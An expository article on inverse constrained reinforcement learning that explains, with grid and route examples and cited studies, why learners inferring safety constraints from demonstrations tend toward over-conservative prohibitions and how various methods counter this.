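# Whether Over-Conservative Inferred Constraints Are an Acceptable Safety Default

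## How a learner infers what is forbidden from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the rules a person was obeying from recordings of that person acting safely. Engineers want such methods for robots and self-driving cars, where many important rules are obvious to people but nobody has written them down.

A person who asks a friend to make toast does not add that the plates should stay whole. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show that a household robot lacks such unstated rules. "Do not break a plate" is hard to write as a formula over joint torques and camera images, and the owner may never think to ask for it. The rule also applies to every chore, whether the robot is serving food or clearing up. *A Comprehensive Survey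 on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from driving. The gap a driver keeps while merging onto a highway can be small in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but has to grow when the cars are fast or the weather is bad. Few drivers could state that function, but they follow it when they drive, and a learner can watch them.

### Rewards, costs and limits

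Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of states and actions. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ (say, the positions and speeds of the cars around it), picks an action $a$ (brake, steer), receives a numerical reward $r(s,a)$, and arrives in a new state. The agent picks actions according to a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

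A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions $c_i(s,a)$, each with a limit $\epsilon_i$. The agent's problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

The agent aims to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total of each cost at or under its limit. A delivery car might earn reward for arriving early and incur a cost of 1 for each collision.

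A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward, but the agent will still take a penalized action if the reward is high enough. In an example adapted from Liu and colleagues, a short route earns 10 but crosses a dangerous spot, while a safe route earns 9. A penalty of 1.1 on the spot reduces the short route to 8.9, so the agent takes the safe route. If the safe route later earns only 8.8, the agent goes back to the short one. A constraint against crossing the spot would still rule out the short route.

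The limit determines how strict the constraint is. If costs are never negative, a limit of zero gives a hard constraint, under which the policy must never incur any cost. A limit above zero gives a soft constraint, which restricts only the average cost. Suppose the car's limit is 0.01 collisions per trip, ignoring discounting. A policy that crashes on one trip in 200 has an expected cost of 0.005 and passes. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also covers a stricter version, in which the total cost of a run must stay within the limit with probability 1. The same policy fails that test because a trip with a crash has a total cost of 1. Much of the work on ICRL assumes hard constraints, on the grounds that safety rules and physical laws are usually of that kind.

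### The loop

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) usually takes the reward as known and infers only the constraint. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, justify this by arguing that most objectives have the form "do this while not doing that", and that the first half is often easy to write down. In their example, an agent earns more reward the faster it reaches its goal, and it can cross either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The simulator where the agent trains has no lion. The expert takes the upper bridge. A learner that knows the reward can work out that the expert gave some of it up, and can infer that the lower bridge is off limits without knowing about the lion.

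The inference usually runs as a loop:

1. The designer fixes a reward, such as short travel time, that the demonstrator was presumably pursuing. The loop does not revise it.
2. The learner trains a policy to maximise that reward under its current constraint. A common technique subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, and raises the multiple for as long as the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit.
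3. The learner runs the policy and compares the states and actions it produces with those in the demonstrations.
4. The learner updates the constraint, raising the cost of what the policy did and the demonstrator did not, and lowering the cost of what the demonstrator did.
5. The learner goes back to step 2, and stops once the policy behaves like the demonstrator.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this inference on a grid. In the first round, the policy takes a straight path to the goal, and the learner marks as forbidden a region on that path that the demonstrator never entered. The next policy takes another path that the demonstrator did not use, and the learner marks part of that path as forbidden too. The rounds continue until the policy reproduces the demonstrated path.

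Kim and colleagues describe the process as a game between two players. One picks the policy that gets the most reward under the current constraint, and the other picks the constraint that penalizes this policy the most relative to the demonstrator. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the same method, with a classifier as the constraint, trained to distinguish the policy's states from the expert's. The classifier therefore flags states that differ from the expert's, only some of which are dangerous.

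Anwar and colleagues represent the constraint with a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1, near 1 for allowed and near 0 for forbidden. The cost is one minus that number. To score a whole trajectory (a run of states and actions), the learner multiplies the numbers along it. The network never outputs exactly 1, so a cost limit of zero would rule out every policy. Anwar and colleagues therefore train under a very small positive limit.

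Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, interpret the network's output as a probability of safety, where "safe" means within the distribution of the expert's demonstrations. They point out that these scores can make the agent too cautious or not cautious enough. Because the scores multiply, a single unfamiliar step with a score of 0.05 lowers the score of an otherwise perfect run to 0.05, and the agent becomes very cautious. But a score of about 0.5 may not keep the policy from taking a step when the reward beyond it is large.

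Under the stopping rule in step 5, the loop ends once the policy matches the demonstrations. The learned constraint can take any value in states that neither the policy nor the demonstrations visit, because its value there doesn't affect the match.

### Many constraints fit the same demonstrations

A grid of nine cells is enough to show the difficulty.

```
T1   T2   T3
S    M    G
B1   B2   B3
```

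The agent starts at S, and its goal is to reach G. It moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and loses one point per move. The direct route, through M, takes two moves. The only demonstration takes the top route, through T1, T2 and T3, which is four moves.

If the demonstrator was competent and the assumed reward is right, M must be forbidden, because going through it would have saved two points. Blocking M alone is enough to explain the demonstration: with M closed, no route is shorter than four moves. Blocking M, B1, B2 and B3, which closes every cell off the path, explains it equally well. So does everything in between. There are eight ways to leave the bottom cells open or closed, and the demonstrator's route is a best route under all eight. A hundred more recordings of the same trip would not show a single bottom cell to be safe. (Whether they should count as evidence *against*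 the bottom row depends on how the learner models a choice between equally good routes, a matter for the likelihood calculation in the next section.)

The demonstrations lack identifiability, meaning they are not enough to single out the true constraint. Kim and colleagues note that if two constraints differ only on states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, accept this and try to recover a set of constraints that fit, whereas most methods return one. A larger grid adds another ambiguity. If the direct route crosses five cells, a detour shows that at least one of them is closed but not which.

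Even a well-supported boundary may not be the boundary of harm. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that the methods recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, such as a car moving too fast and too close to a tree to stop. Researchers had commonly assumed that the methods recover the failures themselves. Forbidding the earlier states as well is harmless as long as the car's brakes stay the same, because no safe policy passes through them.

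The prohibitions on B1, B2 and B3 are harder to judge, because behaviour can be missing from the recordings for different reasons. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the example of a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². Recordings of one car on one road contain no speed above 100 km/h, because of the law, and no acceleration above 4 m/s², because of the engine. They would also contain no visits to a side street that the driver had no reason to enter. All three look alike in the data because the model allows the behaviour and the recordings don't contain it.

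So the learner needs a convention for behaviour it has not seen. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds prohibitions one at a time, each time choosing the one that best explains the demonstrations without ruling any of them out. Anwar and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pushes the network's outputs towards 1, which favours fewer prohibitions. On the nine-cell grid, preferring the fewest prohibitions closes M and leaves the bottom row open. The opposite convention closes every cell that is not on the path. Liu and colleagues call that a trivial solution, and it is available for any set of demonstrations.

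### Over-conservative constraints and the forbid-by-default rule

An *over-conservative constraint* is an inferred constraint that forbids behaviour the true constraint allows. If only M is dangerous, a constraint that also forbids B2 is over-conservative, and one that forbids the whole bottom row is more so. The *forbid-by-default rule* forbids all behaviour that the demonstrations do not support. A designer can choose this rule in advance, but whether the resulting constraint is over-conservative depends on facts about the world that the learner may never find out. The rule does not always produce an over-conservative constraint. If the whole bottom row is dangerous, forbidding it is correct.

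A learner can forbid too much even if it adds a prohibition only when doing so improves the fit to the data by more than a set threshold. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method on a six-by-six grid with forbidden water tiles. The demonstrations came from two simulated experts, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, with ten trajectories from each. The method identified the water tiles, but it also prohibited several harmless tiles that neither expert had visited, including an ordinary one near the top right. Two experts with different preferences cover more of the grid than one, but the learner still inferred false prohibitions in the areas they missed.

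A policy can be "supported by the demonstrations" without matching any of them exactly. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply a version of the rule to whole policies, without needing to know the demonstrators' rewards. They summarise each demonstrated policy by its *feature expectations*, the discounted totals of chosen measurements, such as speed or distance, that the policy produces on average. Their method then allows exactly those policies whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones. If one driver is fast and another slow, a policy whose totals lie halfway between theirs is allowed, although nobody drove that way. The allowed policies form the *inferred safe set*, as distinct from the *true safe set* of all policies that satisfy the real, unknown constraints.

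A learner that knows the reward can classify actions the expert did not take. Yue and colleagues divide these actions by whether they would have yielded more reward than the expert's own behaviour. If an action would have yielded more, the expert's avoidance of it is evidence that it is forbidden. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) builds a method on this inference. It uses a learned model of the system's dynamics to generate higher-reward variations on the demonstrations, then trains on them as synthetic examples of forbidden behaviour, without requiring recordings of real violations. If an action would have yielded no more reward, the expert had no reason to take it even if it was safe, so its absence from the demonstrations doesn't show that it is forbidden.

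On the grid, the recorded trip implies that T1, T2 and T3 are allowed and M is forbidden, but it doesn't settle whether the bottom row is allowed. This makes no difference to the trip from S to G, because the agent loses four points either way. But suppose the agent must now go from S to B3. If it treats the bottom row as open, it arrives in three moves. If it treats the row as closed, it has no allowed route and must resort to a *fallback action*, such as standing still. This caution needlessly prevents the errand if the bottom row is dry floor, but saves the agent if there is a second lion at B2. The recorded trip is the same in both cases. How should an agent treat behaviour that the demonstrations don't show to be either allowed or forbidden?

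## Avoided behaviour and behaviour that was merely not shown

Many ICRL methods address this question by calculating which constraint would have made the demonstrations most likely. Scobee and Sastry worked out the calculation for small grids, and Anwar and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. The calculation has a built-in bias, because a constraint scores higher the more undemonstrated behaviour it forbids, whether the demonstrator avoided that behaviour or just had no use for it.

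### The likelihood of the demonstrations

The calculation needs a model of how demonstrators choose. The usual one, the maximum-entropy model, comes from earlier work on inferring rewards. It assumes that people favour trajectories with high reward but sometimes take worse ones. If $C$ is the set of forbidden states and actions, a trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ has probability

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(C)} \;\text{ if } C \text{ allows } \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau' \text{ allowed by } C} e^{\beta R(\tau')}.$$

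The number $\beta$ describes how consistently the demonstrator goes for reward. At zero the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows the demonstrator comes closer to always taking the best allowed trajectory. Scobee and Sastry fold $\beta$ into the reward, which amounts to setting it to 1. The probability of $N$ independent demonstrations is then

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\tau_i)},$$

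provided that $C$ allows all of them. If it forbids even one, the probability is zero.

The learner can't change the product on the right, because the reward and the demonstrations are fixed. It can only change $Z$, a sum of positive terms, one for each allowed trajectory. Forbidding a trajectory that nobody demonstrated removes its term, which always shrinks $Z$ and makes the demonstrations more likely. Scobee and Sastry conclude that a learner free to choose any constraint will always forbid every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations.

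They also assume a uniform prior, meaning that the learner considers all constraints equally plausible before seeing any data. "Everything except the recorded route is forbidden" therefore starts out as plausible as "one bridge is forbidden", and the learner then prefers it because it gives the recorded route a higher likelihood.

If the newly forbidden trajectories had a combined probability $p$ under the model, forbidding them multiplies $Z$ by $1-p$ and raises the log-likelihood per demonstration by $-\log(1-p)$. The learner therefore gains a lot by forbidding behaviour that the model predicted would be frequent, and very little by forbidding behaviour that it predicted would be rare.

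### Three routes

Suppose three routes lead to a destination. Route A has a reward of 2, B has 1 and C has 0, and every demonstration takes B. With $\beta = 1$ and nothing forbidden, $Z = e^2 + e^1 + e^0 \approx 11.1$, so B has a probability of $2.72/11.1 = 0.245$. The same calculation applies to the other cases.

| Forbidden | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
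| Nothing | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| C | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Forbidding A triples the probability of what the demonstrator did, and forbidding C as well raises it to 1, so the likelihood is highest when both are forbidden. The demonstrator gave up a point on every trip by declining A, which is hard to explain unless something was wrong with A. But declining C needs no such explanation, because B was better anyway.

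The difference does show up in how much each constraint raises the likelihood. After ten trips, all on B, the data are about 57,000 times more likely if A is forbidden than if nothing is. Forbidding C as well makes them only a further 23 times more likely. The gap widens with a more consistent demonstrator. At $\beta = 5$, forbidding A raises the probability of B from 0.007 to 0.993, and forbidding C as well adds only the remaining 0.007. A learner that simply maximises the likelihood forbids both A and C, because any gain in likelihood is enough. A real robot has an enormous number of routes like C, each so unlikely that its absence is weak evidence of a constraint, and this learner forbids them all.

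Routes of equal length are harder to interpret. On the nine-cell grid, once M is closed, the top and bottom routes both take four moves. If we ignore wandering paths, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one half and treats every trip as an independent choice. Ten recordings of the top route are then 1,024 times as likely if the bottom row is closed as if it is open, and a hundred recordings look like proof. But a demonstrator who chose the top route at random once and then stuck with it out of habit would produce the same hundred recordings. Those recordings would reflect a single choice, so they would be only twice as likely if the bottom row is closed. We can't tell from the recordings which kind of demonstrator made them.

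### How the training loop creates the same pressure

With continuous states, nobody can add up $Z$ over all trajectories. Anwar and colleagues instead adjust their network $\zeta_\theta$, which scores trajectories between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), by following the gradient of the log-likelihood:

$$\text{gradient} = g_{\text{demo}} - g_{\text{policy}}.$$

Here $g_{\text{demo}}$ is the average gradient of $\log \zeta_\theta$ over the demonstrated trajectories, and $g_{\text{policy}}$ is the same average over trajectories from the current policy. Subtracting the second from the first raises the scores of the demonstrator's behaviour and lowers the scores of the policy's behaviour. These changes cancel out where the two behave alike, but scores fall for behaviour that only the policy shows.

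The inferred constraint therefore depends on which states the policy visits. Anwar and colleagues train the policy with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading its choices, because this makes its behaviour follow the maximum-entropy model. Kim and colleagues describe the side effect using their game between a policy player and a constraint player. With the bonus, a sufficiently flexible policy visits every reachable state with at least a small probability. The constraint player's score is the policy's cost minus the expert's cost. In any reachable state that the expert never visited, the expert's cost is zero, so the constraint player gains by forbidding that state. The result is a constraint against "all untaken" behaviour instead of unsafe behaviour.

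On the three routes, a policy without the bonus would first take A. The constraint player would forbid A, the policy would switch to B, and the loop would stop without ever trying C. But the maximum-entropy model lets a learner cope with demonstrators who don't always choose the best route, and dropping the bonus removes that tolerance. Kim and colleagues instead pool demonstrations of several tasks, so that fewer safe states go unvisited.

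### Adding prohibitions one at a time

The usual remedy is to prefer small constraint sets. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general aim of ICRL as recovering "the minimum constraint set that best explains the expert data", given a known reward. Liu and colleagues write this as a fixed penalty $\alpha$ for each element of the constraint set.

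The penalty, applied to the log-likelihood per demonstration, works on the three routes if $\alpha$ is set correctly. Forbidding A raises this log-likelihood by 1.09, and then forbidding C raises it by another 0.31. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the learner forbids only A. With $\alpha = 0.2$ it forbids both, and with $\alpha = 1.2$ it forbids neither and drives into whatever the demonstrator was avoiding.

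Another way to avoid the trivial solution is to restrict the set of candidate constraints. Scobee and Sastry suggest drawing up a library of plausible constraints from knowledge of the system. *ILCL* (2025) searches only formulas in temporal logic, which express rules about sequences of events, and combines this with a two-player game meant to mitigate "degenerate conservative solutions". Restricting the candidates helps only if they include the true constraint or something close to it.

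Scobee and Sastry's own algorithm builds the constraint up piece by piece, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. It works as follows:

1. The candidates are single states, single actions and single features (such as "this move crosses a green cell").
2. For each candidate, the algorithm computes the share of trajectories that would contain it at least once, under the constraint found so far.
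3. Among the candidates that appear in no demonstration, it picks the one with the largest share.
4. It checks how much closer the new prohibition would bring the model's predictions to the demonstrations. If the improvement is at or below a threshold, it stops. Otherwise it adds the prohibition and returns to step 2.

Prohibitions picked greedily can cover less probability than the best set of the same size, but Scobee and Sastry prove a bound on the loss. After two rounds, the two chosen prohibitions cover at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would cover, and the guarantee never falls below about 63%, however many rounds are run.

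Step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The improvement equals the gain per demonstration given above, $-\log(1-p)$, so the threshold sets a minimum for $p$. Scobee and Sastry use 0.1 in their main results, which means the algorithm forbids something only if the model predicted it on more than about 9.5% of trips. In the three-route example, it would still forbid C, which the model predicts on 27% of trips once A is closed.

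The rule ignores the number of demonstrations, so it can err in both directions. Suppose the model predicts some harmless move on 20% of trips. The move will be missing from five recordings about a third of the time by chance, and the algorithm can then forbid it. Now suppose the model predicts a move on 5% of trips, and it is missing from a hundred recordings. If the move were allowed, this would happen only 0.6% of the time, so its absence is decent evidence of a prohibition, but the algorithm still allows the move.

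Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found prohibited states, a prohibited action and a prohibited feature. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and the model gave that move a low probability even without the ban. Lowering the threshold produced more false prohibitions, while adding demonstrations reduced them. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints fitted the data very closely but were often wrong.

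They then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor that they divided into one-foot cells. They had learned the reward beforehand from people crossing the same floor with no obstacle. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and prohibited three cells outside it. A lower threshold could have captured the missed cells, but it could also have added more false ones.

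All this assumes a known model of the environment with a manageable number of states, a correct reward, and actions with predictable outcomes, since the likelihood formula is exact only for such actions. It also assumes perfect compliance. If one volunteer had stepped on the obstacle, the algorithm could not have prohibited that cell.

### Penalising prohibitions in a neural network

A neural network has no list of prohibitions to count. The term that Anwar and colleagues add to favour fewer of them is

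$$R(\theta) = -\delta \sum_{\tau} \lvert 1 - \zeta_\theta(\tau) \rvert, \qquad 0 \le \delta < 1.$$

The sum covers the demonstrations and the trajectories sampled from the current policy. Each trajectory adds a larger penalty the further its score falls below 1, so training favours a low score only if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty. The penalty does not apply to any other trajectories, so "fewest prohibitions" is a weaker requirement here than on a grid.

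Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, found that such a network can also lose prohibitions it has learned. They trained Anwar and colleagues' method to steer a point robot around an obstacle. By the 18th iteration, the network had marked most of the forbidden area. By the 26th, the policy was staying close to the demonstrations, so it no longer produced examples from the forbidden area, and the network had stopped marking part of that area. By the 30th, the robot was entering it again. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm doesn't have this problem, because it never removes a prohibition.

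Peng and Billard also dispute one of the original results. Anwar and colleagues had compared their method with a plain classifier on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and concluded from the rewards and violations that their method learned the better constraint. Peng and Billard re-ran the original code, compared the learned constraints directly with the true one, and found that the two methods did equally well. The classifier scored states that both the policy and the expert visited at about 0.5, which counted as a small cost at every step. Because the cost limit was zero, the penalty for that cost kept growing, and the robot earned less reward. When Peng and Billard counted only scores below 0.2 as forbidden, the reward eventually caught up. The way policy training uses a learned constraint can therefore make an agent too cautious, even when the constraint is no worse than another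 method's.

### Treating unseen behaviour as unlabeled

Suppose route A has twenty steps, one of which crosses a broken bridge. The demonstrator's refusal to take route A is evidence against the route, but the other nineteen steps may be harmless. If they are, a classifier that labels the demonstrations as allowed and every step on route A as forbidden will mislabel those nineteen.

Peng and Billard handle this with positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a classifier from examples of one class and an unlabeled mixture of both. The demonstrated states are the positive examples. The unlabeled states come from trajectories that earn more reward than the demonstrator did, and so must break a constraint somewhere. A filter discards trajectories that earn less, so route C never enters the data. A memory buffer keeps probably forbidden states from earlier rounds to prevent the forgetting described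 above.

Their first version starts with an ordinary classifier that estimates the probability that a state carries a label, that is, that it comes from a demonstration. It then corrects for the safe states that nobody demonstrated. If a fraction $f$ of all safe states carry a label, then

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{labeled} \mid s)}{f},$$

and the cut-off for "safe" drops from 0.5 to $0.5f$. With $f = 0.4$, a state that the classifier scores at 0.3 has a 75% probability of being safe. A naive cut-off of 0.5 would have forbidden it.

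The correction relies on the strong assumption that every safe state is equally likely to appear in a demonstration. This requires the policy and the demonstrator to visit the parts of the safe region in similar proportions. The assumption fails if, for example, the demonstrator had no reason to enter a safe side street. Peng and Billard also tune $f$ as a setting that reflects the user's belief about how much is forbidden.

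*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) drops the assumption. Its method first measures how far each unlabeled state lies from the nearest demonstrated ones, and states beyond a threshold distance $d_r$ count as reliably forbidden. A classifier then learns to separate these from the demonstrations, and its training leaves out most of the states in between. Peng and Billard note that at $d_r = 0$ the method forbids nearly every state the demonstrator didn't visit, and that a larger $d_r$ makes it more permissive. They concede that choosing $d_r$ can be tricky. For HalfCheetah, they set it by assuming that about 80% of the states an unconstrained policy visited were forbidden.

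The new assumption is that distance from the demonstrations indicates danger, at least along trajectories that earn suspiciously high reward. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target in three dimensions without hitting tall cylinders, using a constraint learned from ten demonstrations. With a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the constraint covered 94% of the truly forbidden space, and the arm was in violation on fewer than 1% of steps. But only 48% of what the constraint forbade was actually forbidden. With a second way of computing the policy, the constraint covered 99.9% of the truly forbidden space, and 42% of what it forbade was actually forbidden. The learned forbidden region was roughly twice as large as the true one, which the violation rate alone would not show.

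The method did better when the constraint was a speed limit. After 30 demonstrations, the overlap between the learned and true constraints (the region both forbid, divided by the region either forbids) averaged 0.87, compared with 0.77 for Anwar and colleagues' method. The resulting policies broke the limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28% for Anwar and colleagues' method.

### Generating the better alternatives

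If undemonstrated behaviour is informative only when it would have been better than what was demonstrated, a learner can search for such behaviour. Zhang and colleagues do this with their method, Counterfactual KKT, which combines evidence from the demonstrated path with evidence from near it.

The first source is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for an optimum under constraints. Let $c \le 0$ mean "allowed". Leaving aside the physics of the system, the conditions at an optimum are

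$$\nabla r = \lambda \nabla c, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda c = 0.$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly the constraint counteracts the reward. If a small change would bring more reward and the expert doesn't make it, $\lambda$ must be positive, and then $c$ must be zero, so the expert is right at the boundary. A driver who would arrive sooner at 101 km/h but stays at exactly 100 reveals a speed limit. Zhang and colleagues train a network so that the demonstrations come close to meeting these conditions. They apply the conditions to each step separately because training on whole trajectories was numerically unstable.

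The second source is a set of synthetic alternatives, or counterfactuals:

1. From the demonstrations, the method learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. It takes a stretch of 24 demonstrated steps and creates 64 variants by randomly changing the actions.
3. It runs the variants and the original actions through the learned model from the same starting state, and adds up the rewards. It also adds an estimate of the reward still to come, so that a variant doesn't win by grabbing reward early and ending up somewhere bad.
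4. It keeps the variants that beat the original and trains the network to score them as forbidden on average.

A variant like route A would pass this test, and one like route C would not. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is optimal and the learned models are exact, every variant that passes must break a constraint at some step. Otherwise the expert could have earned more by following it, without breaking any constraints. They don't expect these conditions to hold exactly, so they checked the variants against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the selected variants broke a constraint. But the training penalises whole variants, and in the worst task a quarter of the states in them were allowed.

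Zhang and colleagues also tested each source separately. They applied the learned constraints to recordings from mediocre policies and counted the transitions (single steps from one state to the next) that each constraint would allow.

| Task | True constraint | Counterfactuals only | KKT only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant with joint-speed limit | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
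| Hopper with foot-angle limit | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah with position limit | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker with speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

With counterfactuals alone, the network forbade everything. It still ranked dangerous states above safe ones more accurately, on average, than the other versions did, but without the demonstrations there was no basis for setting the threshold between forbidden and allowed states. The KKT conditions alone were too permissive in four of the five tasks. Combining the two came closest to the true constraint on average, but it allowed less than the true constraint in every task, and only about half as much in the hopper task.

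Forbidding everything did not reliably make the robots safe. Zhang and colleagues trained each robot's policy only on transitions that the learned constraint allowed. With counterfactuals alone, HalfCheetah committed no violations but had a return of −3, because it barely moved. With the full method, its return was 2,338 and it spent about 54 steps in 1,000 in violation. But the ant with the joint-speed limit spent 163 steps in violation with counterfactuals alone and 15 with the full method, probably because a constraint that rejects every transition leaves the policy almost nothing to learn from.

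The full method produced fewer violations than ICSDICE in all five tasks, with reductions of 35% to 97%, and had a higher return in two. ICSDICE is an earlier method that needs recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. In four simulated mazes, the full method's forbidden regions overlapped the true ones by 0.71 on average, against 0.43 for ICSDICE. The maze comparison does not show how much either method would forbid on its own, because Zhang and colleagues set the cut-off so that each forbade 15% of the maze.

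Counterfactual KKT needs a known reward with a usable gradient, near-optimal experts, and a learned model that stays accurate slightly away from the demonstrations. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a network trained to predict its values, the joint-limited ant's violations rose from 15 steps to 89. The weights of the training terms also depend on the task.

### When the smallest constraint forbids too little

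A learner that prefers the smallest constraint does not prohibit dangers that the demonstrator had no reason to approach. Scobee and Sastry's diagonal move is one example, and the missed obstacle cells are another. Once the algorithm had prohibited enough cells to explain why people walked around the obstacle, prohibiting the rest would have explained little more. The missing prohibitions do no harm on the same trip, because the prohibited cells already make the others unlikely to be visited, but a robot that approaches the obstacle from another side could walk into it.

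The same can happen with three routes. Suppose a landslide has made C dangerous too. The smallest constraint forbids only A. An agent that always takes the best allowed route will take B, and won't find out that C is dangerous until B is closed. An agent that chooses routes as the maximum-entropy model does will take C on 27% of its trips from the start.

Counting prohibitions doesn't reliably prevent over-conservatism either, because one prohibition can cover several routes. Suppose A and C are unpaved and B is paved. "No unpaved roads" and "no route A" are each a single prohibition, but the first covers 75.5% of the model's expected trips and the second only 66.5%. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would therefore choose "no unpaved roads", and would forbid C in its first step even if C is a good gravel road.

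Some researchers would rather err on the strict side. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, want a chosen level of confidence that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one, and accept that it will be very tight when demonstrations are few. Papadopoulos and Vouros train their agent to value actions in undemonstrated states less than demonstrated behaviour, so that it rarely strays, and to look for actions that lead back to safety when it does. Their agent ranks both A and C below B without having to decide whether C is forbidden, although the demonstrator gave up reward only to avoid A.

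## The argument for forbidding everything not shown

A designer may want an agent to avoid both A and C as a matter of policy, and not because a likelihood formula happens to favour it. The best case for this forbid-by-default rule has five premises:

1. The demonstrations are safe.
2. Mixtures of safe policies are safe.
3. Known features capture every cost that matters.
4. The agent has a harmless fallback action for when it finds nothing else it may do.
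5. Nobody can guarantee the safety of anything outside the inferred safe set.

The conclusion is that the agent should treat everything outside the inferred safe set as forbidden.

Lindner and colleagues formalize much of this argument in their method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning). They prove that its inferred safe set contains only safe policies, and that no larger set has the same guarantee. They don't prove that an agent *should* stay inside the set.

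### A safe set made of mixtures

CoCoRL describes each policy by its feature expectations,

$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

which is a list of $d$ numbers, and so a point in $d$-dimensional space. Suppose the two features are speeding and tailgating. Ann speeds on 10% of steps and tailgates on 2%. Ben speeds on 2% and tailgates on 10%. (Percentages are easier to read than discounted totals and work the same way here.) The *convex hull* of some points is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. For Ann and Ben it is the straight line between their two points, and a third driver would usually turn it into a filled triangle. The inferred safe set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every policy whose point lies in the hull of the $k$ demonstrated ones, which means that

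$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = w_1\, \mathbf{f}(\pi_1) + \dots + w_k\, \mathbf{f}(\pi_k)$$

for some weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ that add up to 1, none of them negative.

The method assumes that each true cost is a weighted sum of the features, $c_j = \phi_j \cdot \mathbf{f}$, but it needs neither the weights $\phi_j$ nor the limits $\epsilon_j$. Theorem 1 states that every policy in $\mathcal{S}$ is safe. Write $J_j(\pi)$ for the expected total of cost $j$. Then for any $\pi$ in $\mathcal{S}$,

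$$J_j(\pi) = \phi_j \cdot \sum_i w_i\, \mathbf{f}(\pi_i) = \sum_i w_i J_j(\pi_i) \le \sum_i w_i \epsilon_j = \epsilon_j.$$

The inequality holds because each demonstrated policy is within the limits. So if Ann and Ben are safe, a policy that speeds on 6% of steps and tailgates on 6% is also safe, whatever the limits are.

The hull has flat faces, so a list of linear inequalities describes it exactly. Each inequality has the form of a cost with a limit, so the designer can give the list to an ordinary CMDP solver along with a new reward.

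The proof doesn't use the demonstrators' rewards or skill, an advantage over the likelihood methods. Lindner and colleagues also show that a learner can't always get the same protection by inferring a reward. Suppose an agent has two actions and may use neither more than half the time, so only a fair coin toss is safe. For the coin toss to be optimal under an inferred reward, both actions must earn the same amount. But then always choosing the first action is also optimal, even though it exceeds the limit on that action.

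### How safe the demonstrations are

The guarantee fails if even one demonstrator is unsafe. If the true limit on tailgating is 10% of steps and a third driver tailgates on 30%, the hull expands to include that driver, and the agent is allowed to tailgate on up to 30% of steps. Lindner and colleagues list the assumption that demonstrations are safe as a main limitation of their method.

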